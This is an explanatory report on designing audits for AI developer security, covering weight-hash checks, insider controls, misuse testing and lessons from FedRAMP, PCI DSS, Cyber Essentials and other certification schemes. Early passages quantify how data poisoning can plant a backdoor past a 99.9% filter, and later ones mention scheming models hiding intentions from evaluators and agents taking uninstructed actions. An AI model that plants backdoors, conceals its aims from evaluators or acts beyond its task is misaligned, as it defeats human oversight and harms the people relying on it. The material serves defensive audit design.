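The best candidate for an audit is a hash check on the model's weights. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. When Pellworth approves a model for release, it records and signs the hash. The assessor later picks 20 of the computers that run the model for customers and calculates the hash of the weights on each one. The check fails if any hash differs from the signed record.

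The check is much harder during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed file to compare them with. A matching hash proves only that customers are using the model Pellworth approved. If someone had poisoned the training data, the approved model would carry the hidden behaviour.

A pass mark for the filter that screens training data could be misleading, as a calculation by Banerjee and Aarne illustrates. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Those documents contain about 287,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. An assessor who set the pass mark at 99.9% would approve a filter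 that this attacker could beat.

Banerjee and Aarne also think that questioning a finished model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. They recommend examining the weights and the training data, though attackers may design backdoors to evade those methods too.

### Broader rulebooks for AI systems

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles for organisations that build or run AI systems. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Several requirements are easy to audit, including that developers keep an inventory of their assets, publish a policy on how outsiders can report security flaws, and release hashes for model components they supply to others.

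The rule for weights is weaker. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". One assessor might consider a password and an access log proportionate for Pellworth, while another might expect a separate building. The code also requires designs that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without specifying which attacks or for how long. It only recommends using independent security testers.

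John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, wrote the official *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives worked scenarios for a chatbot, a fraud detector and other systems. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. The guide does not cover misuse of models, although some of the measures would help against it. It also leaves out how to verify that a company meets each provision, because standards bodies write that separately.

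The code is the basis for TS 104 223, a technical specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. The UK government planned to keep its own text in line with ETSI's, so a company that follows one should have little to change to follow the other. A label could use either as a list of topics, but somebody would still have to write the test for a provision like "proportionate protections".

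ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself, and has its managers review the results. An assessor can return pass or fail on all of this. For example, if the managers were supposed to review the risk assessment in May, the assessor can check for minutes of that meeting. But the company has a lot of freedom to decide which risks to accept, and the assessor does not test whether the model performs well, so Pellworth could earn the certificate with a model that gives dangerous answers.

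AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It is a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing from a firm that sells help with certification, lists 51 requirements and 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review the company's operational controls every year, a service BSI offers through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and testers attack the agent at least every quarter. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members.

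The seller's page *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* lists a requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to use other software. A tester can pass or fail a specified agent and set of tools on this requirement, for example by telling the agent to delete a customer's account and checking whether the software blocks the command. The result would be useful to a bank that bought an agent built on Pellworth's model, but the bank would not learn from it whether a Pellworth engineer could steal the model's weights.

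### Turning "protect model weights from insiders" into a test

To make this goal auditable, someone has to decide which events the assessor examines (the population), how many she checks (the sample), what she accepts as proof, and what counts as failure. Pellworth's two-person rule could become the following requirement.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | Two named approvers, neither of them the person asking, approve every copy or export of the weights before it happens. |
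| Population | All copies and exports in the past 12 months, by people and by automated accounts, taken from the storage system's log. |
| Sample | A computer check of the whole log, plus 40 entries that the assessor picks at random and examines by hand. |
| Evidence | Log entries, time-stamped approvals, the list of approvers on each date, and a live attempt to make a copy with one approval. |
| Failure | Any copy without two valid approvals, any copy missing from the log, or a live attempt that succeeds. |

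The population comes from the storage log because the approval system records only copies that somebody asked to make, and Pellworth's backup account made copies without a request. The assessor also checks that the log is complete by searching the company's storage for weight files and matching each one to an entry. A file without an entry is a failure even if the copy was harmless. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents, likewise recommends mapping and restricting the channels through which a person or an AI agent could copy weights.

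The computer check matters because a sample of 40 can easily miss unapproved copies. Suppose Pellworth made 400 copies last year and eight lacked approval. A random sample of 40 would miss all eight about 43% of the time. If only one copy was unapproved, the sample would miss it 90% of the time, and one copy is enough for a thief. A computer can compare all 400 entries with the approvals in seconds. The assessor reads 40 entries herself to answer questions the computer handles badly, such as whether an approver who accepted 30 requests in one minute had looked at any of them.

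Pellworth can pass and still be vulnerable to some insiders. Two approvers could conspire, which is why NIST's catalogue suggests rotating approval duties. An administrator might be able to edit the log. Each gap needs another requirement with its own population and failure condition, so "protect model weights from insiders" may become a dozen separate requirements.

The goal can also be tested directly. RAND's SL3 measures include an elite outside team that tests the company's defences against insider threats. Pellworth could give such a team an ordinary employee's account and four weeks to get the weights out. If the team succeeds, Pellworth has failed the test, however good its paperwork is. An unsuccessful attempt would be weaker evidence that the defences work, because a real employee might have two years and know the building better.

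### Can "the model resists misuse" become a test?

The population here would have to be every request that a malicious customer might write, and nobody can list those or draw a random sample from them. A tester can put together 2,000 known attack prompts, but attackers will look for ones she left out.

The failure condition is also hard to specify. If a single harmful answer counts as failure, every model will fail once someone searches for long enough. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. A developer can add a rule to close one gap, but another will remain. NIST points out that the proof does not reveal where the gaps are. A model that passes such a strict test may therefore have passed only because the assessor stopped searching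 too soon.

Allowing a small failure rate seems more reasonable, but attackers can keep trying. Suppose Pellworth's filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attack prompts. If the attempts are independent, a program that sends 1,000 different prompts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The testers would also need a rule for what counts as harmful, because a partial answer about a software flaw might be useless to a beginner but very valuable to a specialist.

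Vassilev recommends making attacks too expensive through constant testing by specialists, continuous updates and preparation for quick recovery. An assessor could measure part of that expense in hours of work. The requirement might be that three qualified testers, with the same access as a paying customer, spend 200 hours without obtaining a working attack on any of ten named targets. The model would fail if they obtained one, and a buyer can understand a result such as "held for 200 hours in March". The result would still depend on the testers, so two competent firms could reach different conclusions about the same model.

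Some of the work around the model is easier to turn into auditable promises. If Pellworth promises to block every reported jailbreak within seven days, the assessor can compare the date of every report with the date the jailbreak was blocked. If Pellworth promises that every customer's request passes through the filter, the assessor can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter processed, although matching numbers don't show that the filter works well.

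### Can "the model does not access systems in unintended ways" become a test?

An assessor can audit the network part of this goal much as she audits copies of the weights. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies restrict an agent's network access to an approved list where possible and route all its traffic through a monitored gateway. Pellworth could write that its test computers connect only to listed addresses. The assessor would then use a computer to compare every outgoing connection from the past year with the list, and one connection to an unlisted address would be a failure.

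Checking connections against the list cannot show what the agent does at an approved address. If Pellworth lets an agent visit a government website to read its guidance, and the agent submits an application there, every connection still matches the list. To catch this, the assessor needs to know what the agent was supposed to do.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures, whether these are "explicit or implicit". The definition is sensible for a company that wants to learn from its mistakes, but an assessor would struggle to judge what counts as "significant" and to check compliance with rules that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer might say the model obviously wasn't supposed to submit forms, when the written task was only to "complete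 the process".

How an incident is classified also depends on its cause. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into breaking into another company's server, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The server's owner is harmed either way, so a label would have to specify whether such break-ins count.

Direct tests of the model's behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose Pellworth's model completes 300 test tasks without one unauthorised action. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 100 unauthorised actions a day if customers gave the model 10,000 tasks daily. This estimate holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same in both. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a scheming model could hide its intentions from evaluators.

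An assessor can get a firmer answer by testing Pellworth's monitoring. She makes 20 forbidden connections from inside the test environment, at unannounced times, and counts the alerts. Pellworth fails if its staff miss any of the connections or take longer than ten minutes to cut off access. Because she made the connections herself, she knows how many there were, which she could not learn from the company's incident log.

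### Do fixed controls go stale?

One objection to a detailed rulebook is that AI changes faster than committees can revise it. RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and noted that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own security needs. NIST takes Vassilev's proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates.

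Supporters of AIUC-1 answer that frequent outcome tests can keep up. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman discussed how the standard works. The episode's notes describe quarterly updates and pass-or-fail tests using thousands of simulated attacks. Both guests have a commercial interest in the standard, but the approach has advantages, such as letting a company replace its filter with a better one without asking a committee to rewrite a rule.

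The objection that standards soon go out of date applies only to some controls. The rule that two people approve each copy of the weights will still make sense for next year's model. Buildings and chips take years to prepare, so no company could follow a standard for them that changed every quarter. Filters, lists of attack prompts and tests of a model's behaviour do age quickly, and supporters of retesting have the better case for those.

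Retesting also has weaknesses. Passing a large number of simulated attacks means little if the attacks are old or easy. Companies can also practise for the tests, and the *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* page offers an open-source kit of 209 security tests to run before certification. This practice is useful if it leads a company to fix a whole class of weaknesses, but less so if it only teaches the agent to refuse the sentences in the kit. Testers can counter this by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them often. But then results from different dates are not directly comparable, and buyers cannot easily tell whether a falling score reflects a worse model or a harder test.

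A quarterly schedule also leaves gaps. If Pellworth passes on 1 April and releases a new model on 10 April, customers could spend most of the quarter using a model that nobody has tested. Assessors should therefore test each new release as well as testing every quarter. Outcome tests work badly for rare disasters, because a company that has never lost control of its model weights may have good safeguards or may have been lucky. The assessor learns more from the company's logs than from its clean record.

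A label could handle this by setting separate expiry terms for each result. At Pellworth, the finding on two-person approval could keep its two-year term. The misuse result would name the model version and expire after 90 days or at the next release, whichever came first. When Pellworth released its new model on 10 April, the public register would show the misuse result as expired until the testers returned. The finding on copies of the weights would stay in force.

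## How do existing security certifications work, and have they improved security?

Certifiers in other industries have had to decide when to retest and what to do when a system changes. Six of their schemes are most often cited as models for AI. FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government agencies, and Common Criteria certifies products such as smartcards. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover organisations, PCI DSS covers companies that handle payment-card data, and Cyber Essentials is a British scheme for basic protection against common attacks.

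| Scheme | Who writes the requirement | Who assesses | How long it takes | How long the result lasts | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | The US government | An independent assessor; optional for entry-level approval | About two months for the first pilot approvals on the fast route | Open-ended, with yearly assessments and quarterly reports | Federal sales |
| Common Criteria | An international standard; the maker chooses which parts apply | An accredited laboratory; a national body issues the certificate | Months or years | Usually up to five years, for one fixed configuration | Sales to buyers that insist on the certificate |
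| SOC 2 | The US accountants' institute; the company designs its own controls | An accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 months of records, plus the audit | Customers usually expect a new report each year | A critical report, and perhaps customers |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies | A certification body | Usually months | Three years, with yearly visits | The certificate, and contracts that depend on it |
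| PCI DSS | A council that the card companies founded | A qualified assessor, or smaller merchants themselves | Varies with the size of the card systems | One year | Possible fines, and in the end the right to take cards |
| Cyber Essentials | The UK government | A licensed certification body | Usually days or weeks | One year | Some government contracts |

Applicants pay for their own assessments in all six, so every assessor has some commercial reason to please them, as the firms competing for Pellworth's business did.

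### FedRAMP and its faster route

Under FedRAMP's original route, a cloud provider first wrote a plan describing its existing and planned security controls. GAO's *Cloud Security*, a report from the US government's audit office, describes the next steps. The provider hired an outside assessor and found a sponsoring agency. The assessor planned the tests with the agency, examined the service and reported the results. The provider scheduled fixes for the remaining weaknesses. The agency then reviewed the file, did its own risk analysis and decided whether to authorise the service. FedRAMP's staff also read the assessor's documents before listing the service, and other agencies could reuse the work.

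Eight providers gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates vary partly because the providers counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Most agencies that sponsored a provider spent between $69,000 and $400,000.

Providers that failed to gain FedRAMP approval did not always lose their federal customers. Agencies must use FedRAMP-approved services, but nine reported using unapproved ones in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. GAO attributes this partly to weak monitoring by the White House budget office. GAO also found that agencies' use of FedRAMP authorisations had grown by 60% in under four years, but that figure does not measure whether approved services suffer fewer breaches.

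FedRAMP's faster route, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. The first pilot approvals came about two months after submissions opened, but the *20x Phase 1 Recap* records that FedRAMP staff finished only 13 of 26 reviews during that phase. The route opened to all providers in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

Providers on the 20x route report against Key Security Indicators, which are measurable outcomes such as logging every change and restricting network traffic. Agencies' software can read some of the evidence. Assessors then check whether the provider implemented what it documented and whether the implementation produces the intended results. FedRAMP tells them to check both by examining the running service, because documents cannot prove that a measure exists or works. Pellworth's assessor did the same when she opened the storage log.

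A FedRAMP application must include the provider's own checks from the previous seven days. After approval, providers file quarterly reports that list accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). They must report serious incidents within 15 minutes at the highest security class, and minor incidents within a business day at the lowest classes.

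FedRAMP certification has four classes, from A for newcomers to D for the most sensitive systems. A provider can qualify for Class A with a SOC 2 report from the past 12 months, and an independent check of the rest of its application is optional (FedRAMP, 2026). Two "FedRAMP certified" services may therefore have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

AI companies were early users of the route. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced approval under the pilot for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported on 3 November that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had become the first company to earn Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, under the final rules. Nearly 100 other products were in progress, including some from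 Anthropic.

Perplexity's certificate mainly covers how its service protects the government's data. When FedRAMP listed ChatGPT Enterprise for priority treatment, its reasons included business features and guaranteed separation of data. The incident rules define a reportable incident as one that affects, or probably affects, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If a thief copied Pellworth's weights from training computers that held no federal data, the theft would not be reportable under that definition. An agency that wanted to know whether Pellworth could keep its weights from a foreign government would need another assessment.

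According to *Time for a Change*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, the rules now largely leave providers to define and justify their own security methods. This suits a field where techniques change quickly, but it also makes the assessor more important, since a provider can define a weak method and then follow it faithfully. FedRAMP (2025) had already narrowed the aim of its final reviews, which now give agencies the information to judge risk for themselves rather than trying to eliminate all of it.

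### Common Criteria

A Common Criteria evaluation starts with the maker defining the product, specifying what it does and choosing the level of assurance to claim (Matyas and Svenda, 2026, *sec-certs*). The maker usually works from a template for that type of product. An accredited laboratory then checks the product and how the maker developed it against these claims, and a national body issues the certificate. A higher assurance level means that the laboratory looked more closely, but the product may have no more security features than one at a lower level.

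The maker defines what the laboratory examines, so a certificate can rest on assumptions that few buyers would accept. The evaluation of one certified version of Windows assumed that the computer's users were well managed and not hostile, according to an earlier study cited in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

Janovsky and colleagues also produced some of the best data on any of these schemes. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the certified products with known flaws in a US government database. They found at least one flaw in 362 products, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 13% of the certificates with any product in the database, and smartcard makers rarely report flaws there.

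About 59% of the flaws became public after certification. Laboratories are not necessarily at fault for missing these, since researchers keep inventing attacks. The other 41% were already public, although makers may have fixed some of them in the versions that laboratories tested.

If closer examination makes products safer, products certified at higher assurance levels should have fewer and milder flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation between assurance level and the number of flaws was −0.02, effectively zero. The correlation between assurance level and the flaws' average severity was −0.28, a moderate link in the expected direction. Thorough vulnerability analysis and broad test coverage had slightly stronger links with lower severity, at −0.34 and −0.33.

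Evaluation may well help to catch the worst mistakes, but makers who pay for a high level of evaluation may also employ better engineers or sell simpler products with less to go wrong. Counting flaws is also a poor way to measure security, since researchers spend more time attacking popular products.

The scheme looks weaker at handling changes to certified products. Makers can release small repairs without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known flaws. One left a vulnerable feature in place and relied on the guidance document to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and repaired three flaws that were public before the certificate was issued. Several makers argued that a flaw was outside the certificate's scope, and gave their reasons in a document that the public cannot read.

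Buyers can also find it hard to trace a flaw from one certified product to another. In 2017, researchers discovered that a code library in certified Infineon chips generated cryptographic keys so weak that an attacker could work out the secret key. Estonia's national identity cards used the library, but the government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. A June warning to EU members had named other products. More than 100 certificates referred to the chips in those products, but Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different chip with the same library. A hospital that bought an agent built on Pellworth's model would have the same trouble if the public register listed companies but not which products use which models.

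### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen to meet the accountants' criteria. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of those controls as of one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests samples from a period of several months to see whether the controls worked, and lists any exceptions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* explains that the main readers are corporate customers, not investors. Customers can learn quite a lot from the whole report, but many people see only the logo.

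To get ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a company sets a scope, assesses its risks and selects controls to address them. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, then visits to check that staff follow the system, and returns each year. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) describes the standard's controls as more extensive than those in Cyber Essentials.

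A more extensive standard doesn't guarantee that a company has the basics in place. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK government, surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls, which include firewalls and software updates. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Still, the result is consistent with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets a company accept a risk or leave a department out of scope.

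Research on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 often relies on surveys of certified firms. Mirtsch et al. (2021), for example, asked 125 certified firms in Germany about their motives, the effects they had experienced and the obstacles they had met. Such a survey is useful to a company considering certification, but it can't show whether the certificate prevented any breaches because it includes no uncertified firms for comparison.

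Both certificates depend on an auditor who looks at real evidence. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits, of producing fake evidence and drafting auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without checking (*Delve*, 2026). Delve denied the allegations and said it had never signed an audit report, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). The claims remain allegations, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones held liable.

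Any scheme that accepts SOC 2 reports in place of its own checks, as FedRAMP does for Class A, would also take on this risk. FedRAMP asks those applicants for the complete report and for verified documents about the audit engagement. These should expose an audit that never took place, but it would be much harder to catch a real accounting firm that signed the report without checking the evidence.

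### PCI DSS

The payment-card standard has 12 broad requirements, including protecting stored data, testing security systems and keeping a security policy. Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low* describes the requirements as essential for merchants and processors that accept, store or transmit card data. Large merchants hire an assessor every year, while many small ones fill in a questionnaire. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts with merchants' banks, so merchants cannot easily ignore it and keep taking cards.

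Verizon, a telecommunications company, assesses merchants and investigates breaches. Its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) covers nearly 300 card-data breaches that the company investigated between 2010 and 2016. None of the breached organisations was fully compliant when it was breached.

Chance can't explain why none of the nearly 300 breached organisations was fully compliant. Of the organisations Verizon assessed, about 11% were fully compliant at an interim check in 2012, the worst year in its figures, and 55% were in 2016. If breached organisations had been compliant at even the 2012 rate, the chance of finding none that complied would be less than one in a trillion.

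Compliance may well protect companies, but the way investigators measure it could also explain why breached companies are found non-compliant. After a breach, investigators can trace the thief's actions to the control that failed, and one failed control means the company was not fully compliant. An ordinary assessor might have passed the same company a month earlier.

The standard's administrators have defended it by similarly arguing that nobody can breach a fully compliant company, so a breached company cannot have been compliant (Vijayan, 2015). If that is true by definition, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Troy Leach, the technology chief of the PCI Security Standards Council, was more careful when asked about Verizon's finding, and said that security "can't start and end with compliance".

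Comparing breached companies with ordinary ones is more informative. According to Prince (2010), in *Verizon*, breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's other clients. This suggests that compliance has some benefit, but also that thieves had got into some compliant companies. However, the investigators examined the breached companies more closely. A fairer test would send the same team into a random group of unbreached companies for the same amount of time.

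*Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (Verizon, 2015) gives stronger evidence about how long compliance lasts. It found that only 28% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after an assessor had validated them. So a buyer who relied on a certificate halfway through its term would usually have been wrong about at least one requirement. Verizon sells assessments and has a commercial reason to publicise such lapses, but lapses like the one at Pellworth, where engineers switched off the two-person rule to meet a launch date, are very common.

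### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials deals with attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked". It has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection from malicious software, and security updates.

For the basic level, a company pays a fee and answers an online questionnaire, and a board member signs the answers. A certification body reviews the answers and any supporting documents, so this is more than self-attestation, but nobody inspects the computers. Pellworth's head of security, who honestly believed that two people approved every copy, would probably have passed. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the company's systems.

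Pye Tait Consulting counted about 31,300 organisations with Cyber Essentials certification in the year to February 2024, of which 9,905 also held Cyber Essentials Plus. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the total at fewer than 1% of eligible organisations. Almost a third of large organisations hold a certificate, a much higher share than among small ones. When Pye Tait asked users their main reason for first joining, the most common answer, at 35%, was that a government contract required it.

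The best-known evidence for the scheme comes from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting cites an NCSC figure, based on claims in 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Comparing customers on the same policy is sensible because it removes differences in coverage. On the day the evaluation came out, the minister for cyber security said in a speech, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. She also said that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

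Government pages now use the 92% figure to advertise the scheme. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* attributes it to organisations with the controls "in place", who are not quite the same group as certificate holders. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* prints it above the words "More resilient". But insurance claims are an imperfect measure of resilience, because a company may not notice a theft of data or may decide that a small loss isn't worth a claim.

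The difference in claims is large, and the controls plausibly work. Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. This is evidence that the controls work when a company has them, but it doesn't show whether the certificate leads companies to adopt them.

### Does certification make firms safer, or do safer firms get certified?

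Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the insurance figures. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance. Suppose also that only careful firms seek a certificate, and that the certificate has no effect on their risk. The certified group would have a claim rate of 1%. If the uncertified group were half careful and half careless, its rate would be 5.5%, so the certified group's rate would be 82% lower.

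These rates are invented, and the real figures probably reflect both selection and the scheme's own effect. Firms that joined because of a government contract may not have been especially careful beforehand, which weakens the case that selection explains everything. However, users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the controls without the scheme. The evaluators suspect that such answers are overconfident, with good reason, since organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their security as those that had one.

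An assessor's findings are more direct evidence of an effect. Marl International, a British lighting company, thought it already had about 90% of the controls in place when it did its self-assessment. The outside assessor for Plus later found faults that Marl's staff had missed, and the company repaired them. Pye Tait Consulting chose this and its other case studies to showcase success, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

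Statistical work on American hospitals comes closest to separating the effect of certification from the tendency of more careful organizations to seek it. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested that they met certain standards, including some for security. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Because the study compared changes, a careful hospital that had fewer breaches to begin with would not count as having improved for that reason alone.

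Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. The rise may have occurred because hospitals began to notice accidents they had previously missed. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

This is better evidence than the insurance figures, although matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as a new manager who cares about security. It also covers attestation rather than independent audits, which might improve security more.

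An earlier study suggests that the effect depends on the organisation. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. A hospital that already watches its networks closely may gain little from a list of basic measures. The same could be true of a large AI developer with hundreds of security staff, unless the list requires more than the developer already does.

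Audits find faults that companies have overlooked, and basic controls stop common attacks. It is still unknown how much of the difference in breaches or claims between certified and uncertified companies comes from certification.

### Would the same methods work for AI developers?

People who want to audit AI companies often borrow from older schemes. Mitch and colleagues borrowed from payment cards, and Brundage and colleagues borrowed from financial auditing. There is a good argument for this where the safeguards are ordinary, such as staff accounts and access logs.

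Sceptics argue that AI is unusual, first because of the gradual changes that worried the Certification Working Group. Critics have long made a similar complaint about Common Criteria, whose certificates each cover a single fixed configuration. If a laboratory needed a year to evaluate Pellworth's model, Pellworth would replace the model before the evaluation was finished. The method would better suit equipment that changes more slowly, such as the chip that stores the encryption keys for the weights.

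FedRAMP's rules on changes offer a more useful precedent. Providers don't have to report routine changes. If a change is new but adds no substantial risk, they must report it within 10 business days of finishing it. For a "transformative" change, which could alter earlier judgements of risk, they must give 30 business days' notice before starting work, then submit final plans and report the results.

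Suppose Pellworth releases a model every month. If each release counted as transformative, the company would have to announce each model before releasing the previous one, but if none did, customers would hear about a new model only after it was running. Pellworth would also classify its own releases, as cloud providers do, and would have a reason to choose the lighter category. An AI scheme could remove much of that choice by listing in advance the changes that require a new assessment, such as moving the weights to another data centre or giving the model access to the servers that store them.

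One advantage of having so few developers is that each can be examined closely. FedRAMP's staff struggled with 26 applications, but a scheme for the six companies that signed the White House accord could spend weeks on each. It could also include tests that would be too expensive for a small shop, such as a month-long attempt by specialists to steal the model weights.

Having so few developers also means that nobody could measure the scheme's effect as insurers have tried to do in Britain. Certification might, for example, halve a developer's yearly chance of a serious theft, from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 430 years of combined records from certified developers and as many from uncertified ones. With three developers in each group, the study would take more than 140 years. Evaluators would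 have to rely on other evidence, such as how many faults the scheme's assessors find and whether the specialists get the weights out.

A more serious difference is that AI developers may face state attackers. Cyber Essentials does not try to stop advanced, targeted attacks, so its insurance record doesn't show how well a developer would withstand an intelligence agency. High-assurance Common Criteria products are supposed to resist stronger attackers, but researchers have found flaws that exposed secret keys in several of them after a laboratory had approved them. An intelligence agency has more money than those researchers and less reason to disclose what it finds.

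In the hospital results, attestation had no visible effect on malicious insiders. This is a concern for AI developers too, because insiders are among the people most able to copy a model's weights, and a checklist of basic measures may do little to stop them.

Finally, the people who run the older schemes can learn from failures. Investigators of card breaches can look across hundreds of cases to see which controls were missing, and the UK government reviews the Cyber Essentials controls every year. RAND's security levels for AI, by contrast, rest largely on expert opinion. An AI scheme could start to build a record of failures by adopting incident reports like FedRAMP's, in which providers give the root cause and the steps they took to recover. It would need to define incidents more broadly, to include unauthorized copying of model weights even when no customer data is affected.

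## Can a label tell buyers anything if nobody has checked?

The older schemes have a mixed record, but all of them use outside assessors for at least some of the companies they cover. A label for AI developers could start without them. Each developer would sign a statement that it meets the requirements, and the scheme would add the developer to a list. Every developer could have the label within a month, whether or not it met the requirements.

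### When does it pay to lie?

In economics, a "signal" is a costly action by a company that reveals a quality buyers can't see. A label works as a signal if its benefit is larger than what a good company pays to get it but smaller than what a bad company would pay, so only good companies apply. Nobody applies if the benefit is smaller than both costs, and if it is larger than both, everyone applies and buyers can't use the label to tell good companies from bad ones.

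Suppose the label would bring Pellworth, an AI developer, $200 million in extra profit, because hospitals and government departments buy only from labelled vendors. If nobody audits the label, getting it takes a few days of paperwork whether or not Pellworth meets the requirements. If Pellworth doesn't meet them, the only extra cost is the expected penalty for lying, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $4 billion before lying loses money on average, because 5% of $4 billion is $200 million. Many managers would refuse to sign a false statement however much they stood to gain, but a buyer can't tell which managers those are.

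The same calculation shows how much an unaudited label will improve security. If the penalty is $100 million and the chance of detection is still 5%, complying saves a developer $5 million in expected penalties. Suppose rebuilding the storage system so that nobody can copy the weights without two approvals would cost $30 million. A developer that cares only about money will sign the statement without doing the work.

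An audit changes these incentives even if the assessor makes mistakes. Suppose the assessor wrongly passes 10% of non-compliant applicants and correctly passes 95% of compliant ones. A non-compliant developer's expected gain from applying falls from $200 million to $20 million, while a compliant developer still expects $190 million. If applying costs more than $20 million, counting the fee, staff time and the embarrassment of failing, non-compliant developers are better off not applying or fixing their security first. A lax assessor who passes half of them raises their expected gain to $100 million, and many more will apply.

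### How much should a buyer believe?

In this example, 40 of 100 developers comply with the requirements. The numbers are invented because nobody knows the real share. A buyer who picks a developer at random has a 40% chance of getting a compliant one. The table shows how that chance changes under four versions of the label. In the two audited versions, all 100 developers apply.

| Version of the label | Compliant developers with the label | Non-compliant developers with the label | Chance that a labelled developer complies | Chance that an unlabelled developer complies |
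|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited; all compliant developers and 80% of the rest claim it | 40 | 48 | 45% | 0% |
| Audited; the assessor passes 95% of compliant developers and 10% of the rest | 38 | 6 | 86% | 4% |
| Audited laxly; the assessor passes 95% of compliant developers and half of the rest | 38 | 30 | 56% | 6% |
| Unaudited; half of compliant developers and 80% of the rest claim it | 20 | 48 | 29% | 63% |

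In the first version, the label raises the buyer's confidence by only five percentage points. She can rule out the 12 developers that won't claim the label, since none of them comply, but it hardly helps her choose among the other 88.

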